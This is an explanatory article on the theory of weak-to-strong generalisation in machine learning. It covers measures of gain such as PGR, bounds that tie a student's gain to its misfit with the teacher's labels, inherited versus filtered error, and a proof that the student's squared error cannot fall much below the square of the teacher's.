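# How far a student model can surpass a weak teacher's labels: known limits and what sets them

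## The teacher, the student and the measures of gain

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a machine-learning model learns a task only from the answers of a less accurate model and becomes more accurate than that model. The weaker model is the teacher and the stronger one the student. Researchers have seen the effect in large language models and have proved that it occurs in networks simple enough to analyse by hand. A student might halve its teacher's error or cut it a hundredfold, depending on how good the teacher was, what the student can represent, how its training works and what it brings from earlier training.

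The current interest dates from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI. Developers steer today's AI systems largely through human ratings of their behaviour, which works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Nobody could reliably rate a million lines of intricate code from a system far more capable than its supervisors. No such system was available to study in 2023, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large models usually beat their teachers but fell short of what they could do with correct labels.

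A teacher first learns from examples with true labels. It then labels a fresh set of inputs, and the student learns from those labels alone. The inputs are fresh because a teacher that had memorised its own training examples would pass their true labels on to the student. The experimenter uses the true function, or target, only at the end, to score both models.

Set-ups within this frame differ considerably. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, give the teacher unlimited true data, so only its small size limits it, and give the student as many teacher-labelled examples as it can use. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, give the teacher a finite, noisy training set and the student a finite number of fresh inputs. "Strong"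 often means bigger, but Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that when data is scarce, a less expressive model can form the better internal representation of the inputs, and they argue that it should then count as the strong one.

### Measuring the gain

Most of the theory concerns the prediction of a number. Write f\*(x) for the target's value at input x and f(x) for a model's prediction. The model's error is the average squared difference between them,

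L(f) = E[(f(x) − f\*(x))²], scaled so that E[f\*(x)²] = 1,

where E denotes the average over inputs. With this scaling a model that always predicts zero scores exactly 1 and a perfect model scores 0. An error of 0.1 means that the model misses a tenth of the target's mean square. Errors above 1 are possible, for a model that is worse than silence. L_T is the teacher's error and L_S the student's, both against the target. Where the task is to choose a class, such as "true" or "false", the error is simply the share of wrong answers. A coin flip on a balanced two-way task then scores 0.5, so a limit proved for squared error does not carry over to classification unchanged.

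To judge a gain one also needs to know how much there was to win. The ceiling is the performance the same student would reach if it trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues combined the three quantities into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75%, and the student's ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 50%. In terms of error, PGR is (L_T − L_S) / (L_T − L_ceiling). A PGR of 0 means no gain, and a PGR of 1 means the student lost nothing by learning from flawed labels. PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. It is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. Wu, Chen and colleagues also point to earlier work on linear regression in which a teacher's labels trained a student better than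 clean labels did, which would put PGR above 1.

PGR is useful in experiments because it puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale. But it can change even when the teacher and student don't. If the ceiling in the example fell to 80%, PGR would rise from 50% to 75%. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the teacher and ceiling are close together. If they were at 88% and 90%, each point of student accuracy would be worth 50 points of PGR, so ordinary sampling noise could look like a large success or failure.

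PGR has a worse defect as a measure of how large a gain can be, because students with very different errors can have similar PGRs. Take a teacher with L_T = 0.01 and a ceiling error of zero. A student with an error of 0.001 has a PGR of 0.90, and a student with a tenth of that error, 0.0001, has a PGR of 0.99. Medvedev and colleagues object to PGR on these grounds, noting that a PGR that approaches 1 as teachers improve shows only that the student's error shrinks faster than the teacher's, not how much faster.

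There are better measures for this purpose, and results in the field mix them freely. An additive gain is the difference L_T − L_S. Charikar and colleagues state their main theorem in this form, guaranteeing a gain at least as large as the student's remaining disagreement with its labels. Additive gains are easy to interpret but, like PGR, they barely distinguish between students whose errors are near zero. The two students above gain 0.009 and 0.0099, while their ratios L_T / L_S are clearly different, at 10 and 100. A single ratio cannot show whether the advantage grows, holds or fades as the teacher gets better, but an exponent can. If L_S behaves like C × L_T^p for some constant C, then p = 1 means that the student always removes the same fraction of the error, and any larger p means that the ratio itself improves with the teacher. The table gives the student's error under three such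 rules, with the PGR in brackets for a ceiling error of zero. The first rule has p = 1 and C = 1/2; the other two have C = 1.

| Teacher error L_T | Student halves the error | L_S = L_T^1.5 | L_S = L_T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 (0.50) | 0.032 (0.68) | 0.01 (0.90) |
| 0.01 | 0.005 (0.50) | 0.001 (0.90) | 0.0001 (0.99) |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 (0.50) | 0.00003 (0.97) | 0.000001 (0.999) |

The two students with PGRs of 0.90 and 0.99 are thus on different curves, and the gap between the curves widens as the teacher improves. The known ceiling on weak-to-strong gains is a limit on the exponent p, which Medvedev and colleagues proved cannot exceed 2 for a broad class of training rules. However, the exponent describes what happens as errors become small, and a large constant can cancel its effect at any realistic error. With C = 100 and L_T = 0.01, for example, the squared rule gives a student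 error of 0.01, the same as the teacher's.

Papers also differ in whether they measure the gain as a power of the number of input dimensions or of the number of training examples. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) say a student surpasses its teacher whenever L_S < L_T, but reserve the name weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where L_S / L_T falls as a power of the number of input dimensions. Wu, Chen and colleagues use the scaling law, the rule by which error falls as training data grows. If the teacher's error falls as 1/√n with n examples and the student's as 1/n, then doubling the data cuts the teacher's error by 29% and the student's by half. A student that only halves its teacher's error at every n has the same scaling exponent as the teacher.

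*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on the few true labels that the teacher used. Unlike the measures above, this ratio shows whether using the teacher is better than skipping it. A student can far outperform its teacher and still do worse than the model trained on the true labels.

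### Where a gain can come from

Once trained, the teacher is a fixed function whose labels depend only on the input, so anyone with a copy of it could generate as many labels as they liked without learning anything new about the target. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, which says that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* about models that train on their own outputs. Such training cannot create information that was not already in the model, and they attribute the observed gains to extracting knowledge that was present but hard to reach.

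The inequality limits information rather than accuracy. It rules out new facts about the target in the labels, but a student can still predict better than its teacher, provided that something other than the labels helps separate the teacher's knowledge from its mistakes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also stresses that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real learner has.

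A small example makes this concrete. Let A and B be two uncorrelated features of the input, each with mean square 1, and let the target be A. The teacher has learned 0.9A + 0.3B. It understates the real signal a little and adds some of an irrelevant feature, so L_T = 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Now let different students fit these labels as closely as they can:

- A student whose features include A but not B settles on 0.9A. Its error is 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's.
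- A student with both features reproduces the teacher exactly and has an error of 0.10.
- A student with only B settles on 0.3B. Its error is 1.09, worse than always predicting zero.

The labels were identical in all three cases, and nothing in them marks the B part as a mistake. Whether the student drops the B part, copies it or keeps only that part depends entirely on the student. The training rule can have the same effect as the student's features. If the student has both A and B but learns A much faster, stopping training at the right moment also leaves it near 0.9A.

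A student with a gain must therefore have imitated its teacher imperfectly. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) separates the student's error against the teacher from its error against the truth, and notes that when the student matches the teacher exactly, its error against the truth equals the teacher's own. The formula Oliveira and Paquette derive has the same endpoint. Their student starts with an error of 1, because it initially predicts zero everywhere, and would reach L_T if training ran forever, so any gain must appear between the start of training and that limit.

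Researchers disagree about which of the student's advantages matters most. Medvedev and colleagues showed that size alone can be enough, in networks with no pretraining. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that a student can also gain by penalising complicated solutions more strongly than a teacher that penalised them too little, by penalising them in a way that fits the target better, or by using broad pretraining to supply difficult features that the teacher lacks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that pretraining is what matters in large language models, but accepts the proofs that simpler systems can do without it. These positions are compatible, but they have different consequences for the size of the gain. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker whose teacher, who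 speaks no Chinese, explains how to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names. The pupil may pronounce the names far better than the teacher, almost entirely because the pupil already speaks Chinese.

### Distillation and boosting

Two older techniques resemble weak-to-strong training but have quite different limits. One is distillation, which also trains a student on a teacher's outputs, but the teacher is ordinarily the better model and the aim is a smaller model that needs less compute. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's output probabilities, its errors fell to 74. That closed 91% of the gap, but the teacher's performance was the top of that gap, whereas in weak-to-strong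 training it is the bottom. The small network also learned from the true labels, which Hinton and colleagues recommend using wherever they exist.

The two kinds of training have different aims, so their gains are measured differently. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat both in one mathematical framework but still need two measures. For a strong teacher, they measure how much lower the student's error is than if it had learned from true examples. For a weak teacher, they use PGR. The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp in practice. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with teachers both larger and smaller than their students, and some students outperformed their teachers. But given enough data or computing power, distillation never produced a better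 language model than ordinary training on real text.

Boosting, whose literature used the phrase "weak to strong" long before 2023, can reach any accuracy short of perfection with enough data. It starts from a weak learner, a procedure whose classifiers are right slightly more often than chance, with probability at least 1/2 + γ. The best-known method, AdaBoost, runs this procedure repeatedly on the same training examples, weighting them differently each time, and combines the resulting classifiers in a weighted vote. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that the number of examples required grows as 1/γ², so a learner with a one-percentage-point edge over chance needs about a hundred times as many as a learner with a ten-point edge.

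Those examples all have true labels, which boosting needs to find where the current vote is wrong so that the next round can concentrate there. A weak-to-strong student has one teacher and no way to check its labels. More labels from the same teacher repeat the same mistakes. Under the training rules that Medvedev and colleagues analyse, if the teacher's squared error is barely below 1, the student's error is also close to 1.

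## How disagreement with the labels limits the gain

A student can improve on its teacher only where the two disagree, so the amount of disagreement limits the gain. This holds for every student, regardless of its size, training method or amount of data.

In classification, a student's accuracy can exceed its teacher's by at most the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose a teacher answers 70% of questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 90% of all questions. The student can reach 80% only if it is right and the teacher wrong on every question where they disagree. Most students fall short of this because some of the disagreements are their own mistakes. On a task with two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. If the student is right in a share q of the disagreements, its gain is the disagreement rate times (2q − 1). With 10% disagreement,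 the student gains 4 percentage points if q = 0.7 and nothing if q = 0.5.

For squared error the measure of disagreement is the misfit, M = E[(s(x) − t(x))²], where s and t are the student's and the teacher's predictions and the average runs over fresh inputs. The square root of an average squared difference behaves like a distance, and Charikar and colleagues prove the triangle inequality for it. The direct route from teacher to target cannot be longer than the route through the student, so √L_T ≤ √L_S + √M, or

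√L_S ≥ √L_T − √M.

A misfit of only a tenth of the teacher's error is enough, in principle, to halve that error. With L_T = 0.10 and M = 0.01, the student's error is at least (0.316 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.047. A perfect student needs a misfit of exactly L_T. Beyond that point, the student's lowest possible error rises with the misfit, and once M reaches four times L_T, the student can at best equal its teacher. The inequality doesn't guarantee that disagreement helps, because with the same L_T and M, the student's error could also be as high as (0.316 + 0.1)² ≈ 0.173.

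### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar and colleagues found conditions under which the student's disagreement always works in its favour. They concern the student's class, meaning the set of all functions that its training could produce. The class must contain the target, and it must be convex: whenever it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Training must also find the function in the class with the smallest misfit. Then

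L_S ≤ L_T − M.

The teacher can be any function. Convexity holds for a common way of adapting a large pretrained model, in which developers keep the model's internal representation fixed and train only a final linear layer.

The proof is short:

1. Split the teacher's error at the student. Since t − f\* = (t − s) + (s − f\*), squaring and averaging gives L_T = M + L_S + 2c, where c = E[(t − s)(s − f\*)]. The theorem follows if c is not negative.
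2. Move the student slightly towards the target. The function s + λ(f\* − s), with λ between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of s and f\*, so it belongs to the class. Its misfit works out at M + 2λc + λ²L_S. No function in the class has a smaller misfit than s, so 2λc + λ²L_S ≥ 0.
3. Divide by λ and let λ shrink to zero. This leaves 2c ≥ 0, and step 1 then gives L_T ≥ M + L_S.

The student is the point of the class nearest to the teacher, and the lines from that point to the teacher and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the class is linear, meaning it contains all sums and multiples of its members, the student can also move directly away from the target. The same argument then shows that c cannot be positive either, so the gain equals the misfit exactly. In the earlier example with features A and B, the student that had only A had a misfit of 0.09, and its error was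 0.09 below the teacher's.

With other convex classes, the student can do better than the theorem guarantees. Let the target be the constant 1, let the teacher always predict 3, and let the student choose any constant up to 2. The student chooses 2, with a misfit of 1. The teacher's error is 4, so the theorem guarantees a student error of at most 3. The student's actual error is 1, the lowest value the triangle inequality allows.

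In practice the class rarely contains the target exactly, and the data are finite. If the best function in the class still has an error of ε, and the student trains on n labelled inputs, Charikar and colleagues have to add to the bound one term of order √ε and two that shrink as n^(−1/4). Halving the last two takes sixteen times as much data. The √ε term can remove the guarantee even with unlimited data. With a teacher error of L_T = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, their proof adds at least 2ε + 2√(εL_T) ≈ 0.083, so the bound guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than that.

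Results on artificial data were much closer to the ideal than these terms would suggest. Charikar and colleagues built targets from a random five-layer network with a linear layer on top, and pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on ten related tasks. Over 100 new tasks, the gain almost equaled the misfit, as expected from the proof for a linear final layer. The two stayed close when they added a nonlinear function after that layer, although the class was then no longer convex and the theorem did not apply.

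Charikar and colleagues also tried real data on the physical properties of molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The teachers were two-layer models of various widths, pretrained for two epochs. The gain again tracked the misfit. They then used the theorem to choose among students with different teachers, picking the one with the smallest L_T − M. The table gives the results in each dataset's own units.

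| Dataset | L_T − M for the chosen student | Its actual error | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets. But L_T − M failed as an upper limit on the student's error on all three. On Lipop, the student's error exceeded it with all eight teachers, by 0.04 to 0.17. On the other two datasets, some values of L_T − M were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. So the extra terms matter on real data, and L_T − M is more useful for ranking students than for predicting their errors.

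Another experiment reversed the roles, so the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. The misfit now matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The teacher's labels were nearly correct, so almost all of the disagreement came from the student's inability to fit them. A large misfit therefore indicates a large gain only if the student can represent the target.

### Extending the guarantee to classifiers

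Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for a single question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the projection argument to this loss. In place of squared distance they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities p and q,

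KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the student's model class is convex and contains the target, the student's average cross-entropy against the target is at most the teacher's minus the average of KL(s‖t), where s is the student's prediction and t is the teacher's. This bound has the same form as the one for squared error, with KL(s‖t) as the misfit.

The order of s and t matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training on a teacher's probabilities minimises KL(t‖s), which penalises the student most for giving a low probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a high one. The proof instead requires training to minimise KL(s‖t), with the student first, which penalises the student most for giving a high probability to an answer to which the teacher gives almost none.

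Convexity is also harder to obtain. A standard classifier ends in a logistic layer, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the average of two logistic functions is not in general a logistic function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the outputs of k logistic layers. This adds an error term of order 1/√k for two classes and √(c/k) for c classes, which is not negligible for an image task with 1,000 classes and k = 100.

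With k = 100, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 language model to teach three larger ones on four text tasks. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which cannot happen when the inequality's conditions hold. The target was again the likely cause. The students kept a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels, so their classes did not contain the target. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju scored teacher and student against the best student trained on true labels, instead of against the labels themselves, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

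The guarantee covers only the loss, which can fall without the student getting more answers right. On a question whose answer is yes, a student that raises the probability of yes from the teacher's 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.11 without changing the answer. In these experiments, accuracy mostly rose along with the misfit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Inherited and filtered error

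The misfit is known only after training, so it is more useful for explaining a gain than for predicting one. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) instead start from the teacher's error and work out how much of it the student will copy. Their answer is exact for a student with a linear class and unlimited data.

Such a student projects the teacher's labels onto its class: it keeps whatever it can represent and drops the rest. Write the labels as f\* + e, where e is the teacher's error at each input. The student loses the part of f\* that it cannot represent and keeps the part of e that it can. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares simply add:

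L_S = L_ceiling + inherited error.

Here L_ceiling, the ceiling error, is the mean square of the part of the target that the student cannot represent. The inherited error is the mean square of the part of e that the student can represent. The remainder of the teacher's error is the filtered error, so L_T = inherited error + filtered error. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

gain = L_T − L_S = filtered error − L_ceiling.

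Compared with the teacher, the student avoids the mistakes it cannot copy but adds error where it cannot express the truth. In Li and Cai's example, the teacher's error is 5 and the ceiling error is 2, in units where the target's mean square is not 1. If the student inherits 1 of the teacher's 5, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 2 lower than the teacher's. If it inherits 4, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 higher.

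The teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling are the same in both cases. Li and Cai prove that, given enough dimensions inside and outside the student's class, any student error from L_ceiling to L_ceiling + L_T is possible, which here is the range from 2 to 7. So whenever L_ceiling lies strictly between zero and L_T, it is impossible to predict from those two numbers even whether the student will gain. This is a problem for the common practice of choosing the most accurate available teacher, because a less accurate one can be better if its mistakes are of a kind the student cannot represent.

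In the earlier example with three students, the target was A and the teacher had learned 0.9A + 0.3B, so L_T = 0.10.

| Student's features | L_ceiling | Inherited error | L_S | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | −0.99 | 0.81 |

When L_ceiling is zero, the gain equals the misfit, as Charikar and colleagues proved for a linear class. The student with only B has by far the largest misfit and by far the worst result, because it dropped the useful part of the labels.

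The clean split into ceiling and inherited error holds only if the student is a pure projection. Many training rules also shrink the student's predictions towards zero, and this bias can cancel some of the teacher's error. Li and Cai give a simple example in which the target is 1 and the student always predicts half of whatever label it receives. With true labels, the student predicts 0.5 and has an error of 0.25, so it does worse than a perfect teacher. If the teacher instead predicts 2, which is an error of 1, the student predicts 1 and is exactly right. Its PGR is then 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Flawed labels can therefore train a student better than clean ones, but only when the student's shrinkage happens to offset the teacher's overestimate.

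### Why more capacity can help or hurt

A larger student class is more likely to contain the target, but it also contains functions closer to the teacher's labels, which reduces the misfit. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues is therefore not an argument for using the largest possible student.

By the exact identity, when a linear student gets a new feature that has mean square 1 and is uncorrelated with its existing features, L_ceiling falls by the square of the target's weight on that feature, and the inherited error rises by the square of the teacher's error on it. The new feature therefore helps only if the target's weight is larger in absolute value than the teacher's error. For the student with only B, adding A removes 1 from the ceiling error and adds 0.01 of inherited error. For the student with only A, adding B leaves the ceiling error unchanged and adds 0.09 of inherited error,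 which eliminates its entire gain over the teacher.

The best student capacity for a task thus depends on the teacher. If a teacher improves evenly across features, its error on each one shrinks while the target's weights stay the same, so more features become worth including in the student.

A student that can represent the teacher's labels exactly gains nothing if it has unlimited data and simply minimises its misfit, however low its ceiling error might be. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the same holds for cross-entropy, where the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero if the teacher's function lies in the student's class. Large language models are flexible enough that this could happen to them, so to gain anything they need some constraint beyond the limits on what they can represent, such as early stopping.

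### How shared features set the inherited error

How much error a student inherits depends on where the teacher's mistakes lie relative to the student's features. Dong and colleagues analyze this dependence for a teacher whose mistakes come from noise in its own training labels, in a setting where both models can represent the target almost perfectly.

Let the teacher use d_T feature dimensions and the student d_S. Let d_O measure their overlap, from 0 when the two sets of features have no direction in common up to the smaller of d_S and d_T. The student trains on N teacher-labelled inputs. If noise accounts for nearly all the error and the features follow a Gaussian distribution, then

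L_S / L_T ≈ d_O/d_T + (d_S/N)(1 − d_O/d_T).

The student inherits all the noise in the features it shares with the teacher, and adding more labels doesn't remove it. The noise in the teacher's other features is unrelated to anything the student can represent, so it acts like random label error and averages out as N grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. If the teacher uses the shape of the body and the student uses only the logo, the teacher's mistakes about shape will be effectively random for the student.

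Dong and colleagues ran simulations with d_T = 200 and d_S = 100. With an overlap of 10, the formula puts the student's error at 14.5% of the teacher's for N = 1,000 and 5% for unlimited N. With an overlap of 90, these figures rise to 50.5% and 45%. The simulated errors followed the theory. In the high-overlap case, the student still beat its teacher but did worse than the same model trained directly on the teacher's few true labels. When the researchers reduced the noise until it was no larger than the models' representation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat the teacher.

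The pattern also appeared, less exactly, when the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs. The student was the image model CLIP, and the teachers were five image networks of different depths. PGR tended to be higher when a smaller share of the teacher's features overlapped with the student's. It also rose when the researchers added noise to the training labels, but noise also widens the gap to be closed, so the higher PGR does not make noisy labels desirable.

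A student can fail to surpass its teacher even when their features differ. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with misleading regularities, such as photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If the unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the student's inputs, the student always surpasses the teacher given enough labels, and by more when their features differ. If the proportions do not match, the student can fail even with unlimited labels.

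Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a teacher that errs mainly because its features cannot express the target. They show that the average squared gap between the student's predictions and those of its ceiling is approximately

‖P_S(I − P_T)y‖² / n,

where y lists the true labels of the student's n training inputs. Reading from the right, I − P_T removes from those labels whatever the teacher can learn, and P_S keeps only what the student can represent. The result is the part of the truth that the student could have learned and the teacher left out. The student copies the omission, even though it has the features to fill it in.

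According to Dong and colleagues, the student does best when it shares few features with its teacher, while according to Xue and colleagues, it does best when the teacher covers as much as possible of what the student can represent. These accounts are compatible because they concern different errors. A teacher can err because of noise in the features it has or because it lacks others. In both cases, the student inherits the errors that fall within its own features. The ideal teacher would therefore cover everything the target needs and confine its noise to features the student lacks.

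The size of P_S(I − P_T), which leaves out the labels y, depends only on the two models' representations. Xue and colleagues computed it for different teachers of the same student, using 150 small molecular models as teachers and, on text tasks, 52 language models. They found that it correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they retrained every layer of a large student, a much more complicated process than the theory describes. The measure can rank teachers, but it cannot give the size of the gain, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data alone cannot even determine whether the gain is positive or negative.

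Xue and colleagues also constructed a case in which the student appears not to disagree with its teacher. The target is a signal y with mean square 1. The teacher sees only a blend of y and unrelated noise z, which also has mean square 1, and its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.4² + 0.49² ≈ 0.40. The student has y itself as a feature, along with a very large number of tiny random features. These let it memorise the teacher's training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, so its disagreement on the training inputs is close to zero. On fresh inputs the memorised part has almost no effect, and the student predicts about 0.6y.

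The student's misfit on new inputs is therefore 0.24, and its error is 0.16, exactly 0.24 lower than the teacher's. Disagreement on new inputs limits the gain, so a student that closely matches the labels during training can still outperform the teacher. The student removed all of the noise z, but it could not undo the teacher's understatement of y, because a weak signal can't be told apart from an understated one using the labels. In this example, the student's error is the square of the teacher's (0.16 = 0.40²) for any blend of signal and noise.

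## Why the student's squared error cannot fall far below the square of the teacher's

The misfit inequalities do not rule out zero error for a student that can represent the target but nothing else the teacher has learned. However, Medvedev and colleagues proved that under most standard training rules, the student's squared error cannot be much lower than the square of the teacher's. The obstacle is the same as in the signal and noise example above, where the student removed all of the noise but could not correct the teacher's understatement of the signal.

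### Training that does not overshoot

The theorem covers any training rule whose result is shrinkage-optimal. A predictor f is shrinkage-optimal with respect to labels g if

E[(f − g)²] ≤ E[(αf − g)²] for every α between 0 and 1.

Under this condition, multiplying all the predictions by 0.9, 0.5 or even zero never brings them closer to the labels. A predictor can therefore understate its labels overall but not overstate them. A model that predicts 2 whenever the label is 1 violates the condition, because halving its predictions would make them exact. A model that predicts 0.5 whenever the label is 1 satisfies it, because only scaling up would help.

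A simpler form is easier to use in proofs. As α varies, the right-hand side traces a parabola with its lowest point at α = E[fg]/E[f²]. The predictor is shrinkage-optimal exactly when that point lies at 1 or beyond, which means that

E[f²] ≤ E[fg].

Several common training rules always meet this condition, given enough labels to stand in for the average over all inputs:

- **Least squares on fixed features.** Scaling the weights down gives another function that the model could have chosen, and least squares has already chosen the best one. Here the two sides are equal.
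- **Gradient flow from zero, stopped at any time.** Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With fixed features, the labels split into uncorrelated components, and by time t the model has learned a share c = 1 − e^(−λt) of each, where λ is the speed at which it learns that component. A component with mean square v adds c²v to the left-hand side and cv to the right. Since c is never above 1, c² is never above c.
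- **Convex penalties that are smallest at zero.** Scaling a predictor down never increases such a penalty. If it also improved the fit, training would have chosen the smaller predictor.
- **Convex classes that contain zero.** The class contains every scaled-down version of each of its members, so the best fit in the class already beats them all.

Ordinary gradient descent also gives a shrinkage-optimal student if its steps are small, but a large step can carry a component past its label. The student need not be linear in its labels, although the exact identity of Li and Cai requires that. A deep network that ends in a linear layer is shrinkage-optimal once that layer has fully converged, because scaling down the layer's weights then cannot reduce the error.

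### The student's ball

The theorem states that if the teacher is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the target, and the student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the teacher's predictions, then

L_S ≥ (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² / 4 ≥ ¾L_T².

The proof is easiest to follow if we picture each function as a point in space. The length of f, ‖f‖ = √E[f²], is its distance from the zero function. The target f\* then lies at distance 1 from zero, and a model's error is its squared distance from the target.

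In this picture, f is shrinkage-optimal with respect to g exactly when it lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to g. To check this, expand the squared distance from f to the ball's centre, g/2:

‖f − g/2‖² = ‖f‖² − E[fg] + ‖g‖²/4.

This is at most ‖g‖²/4, the squared radius, exactly when E[f²] ≤ E[fg]. For a teacher t trained by least squares, the bound takes four steps:

1. Find the teacher's length. Least squares gives E[t²] = E[tf\*], so L_T = 1 − 2E[tf\*] + E[t²] = 1 − E[t²]. The length of t is therefore √(1 − L_T).
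2. Confine the student. It must lie in the ball with centre t/2 and radius √(1 − L_T)/2.
3. Measure the distance from the target to that centre. Its square is 1 − E[tf\*] + E[t²]/4 = L_T + (1 − L_T)/4 = (1 + 3L_T)/4.
4. Subtract the radius. No point of the ball is closer to the target than (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))/2, and squaring this distance gives the bound.

Other shrinkage-optimal teachers, such as one trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, can be shorter than a least-squares teacher with the same error. A shorter teacher confines the student to a smaller ball whose centre is further from the target, so the student's lowest possible error is at least as high. The least-squares teacher is therefore the most favourable case for the student, and its lower bound on the student's error holds for all shrinkage-optimal teachers.

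To see how the bound compares with L_T², multiply and divide by the sum of the two square roots, which turns it into

4L_T² / (√(1 + 3L_T) + √(1 − L_T))².

The denominator is 4 when L_T is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 16/3 at L_T = 2/3. The bound therefore lies between ¾L_T² and L_T², and it is close to L_T² when the teacher is very good or very bad.

In the running example with features A and B, the teacher's error was 0.10, and the student that had only A reached 0.01. The lowest error the theorem allows for that teacher is 0.0092, so even a more elaborate student could have done only slightly better.

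### What a poor teacher rules out

The table gives the lowest student error the theorem allows, and the largest error ratio and highest PGR that this error would permit if the ceiling error were zero.

| L_T | Lowest possible L_S | Largest possible L_T / L_S | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 101 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
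| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

A barely competent teacher cannot produce a good student. If the teacher's error L_T is 0.99, the student's error is at least 0.90, however many labels it sees. This is because a shrinkage-optimal teacher with that error has a length of at most √0.01 = 0.1, so its predictions are typically at most a tenth the size of the true values. A shrinkage-optimal student can't be longer than its teacher, so its predictions are also far too small. Boosting avoids this problem only because it has true labels.

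The student's error can also approach zero only if the teacher's does. A student error of 0.01, for example, requires a teacher error of no more than about 0.105. The limit is less restrictive for better teachers, because the permitted ratio of the teacher's error to the student's grows without limit as the teacher's error approaches zero. A project that needs a very accurate student can therefore use a moderately accurate teacher, but not a poor one.

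These figures depend on the choice of zero point. Suppose the task is to predict ages with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the teacher's average squared error is 50. The ages have a mean square of 40² + 10² = 1,700, so L_T is about 0.03 and the theorem gives only a weak lower bound of about 1.4 on the student's average squared error. If both models fit the average age freely by least squares, the proof also works for deviations from the average. The deviations have a mean square of only 100, so L_T is 0.5 and the student's average squared error is at least 19. When the models can easily learn the average, it is more useful to compare them with always predicting the average than with always predicting zero.

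### Why perfect features are not enough

The student's features determine where in the ball the student ends up, but the ball itself depends only on the teacher. The theorem's limit therefore holds for students of any size and, as Medvedev and colleagues stress, for students whose features are more informative because of pretraining or for some other reason.

The most favourable case is a student whose only feature is the target f\* itself. Least squares gives this student the multiple of f\* that best fits the teacher's labels. For a least-squares teacher, that multiple is E[tf\*] = 1 − L_T, so the student predicts (1 − L_T)f\*. These predictions contain none of the spurious patterns in the labels, but they still fall short of the target by L_T f\*, so the student's error is exactly L_T².

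Starting the same student at f\* would not help if training then ran to completion. With L_T = 0.5, a student that predicted f\* perfectly could fit the teacher's labels better by halving all its predictions, and training would push it to do so.

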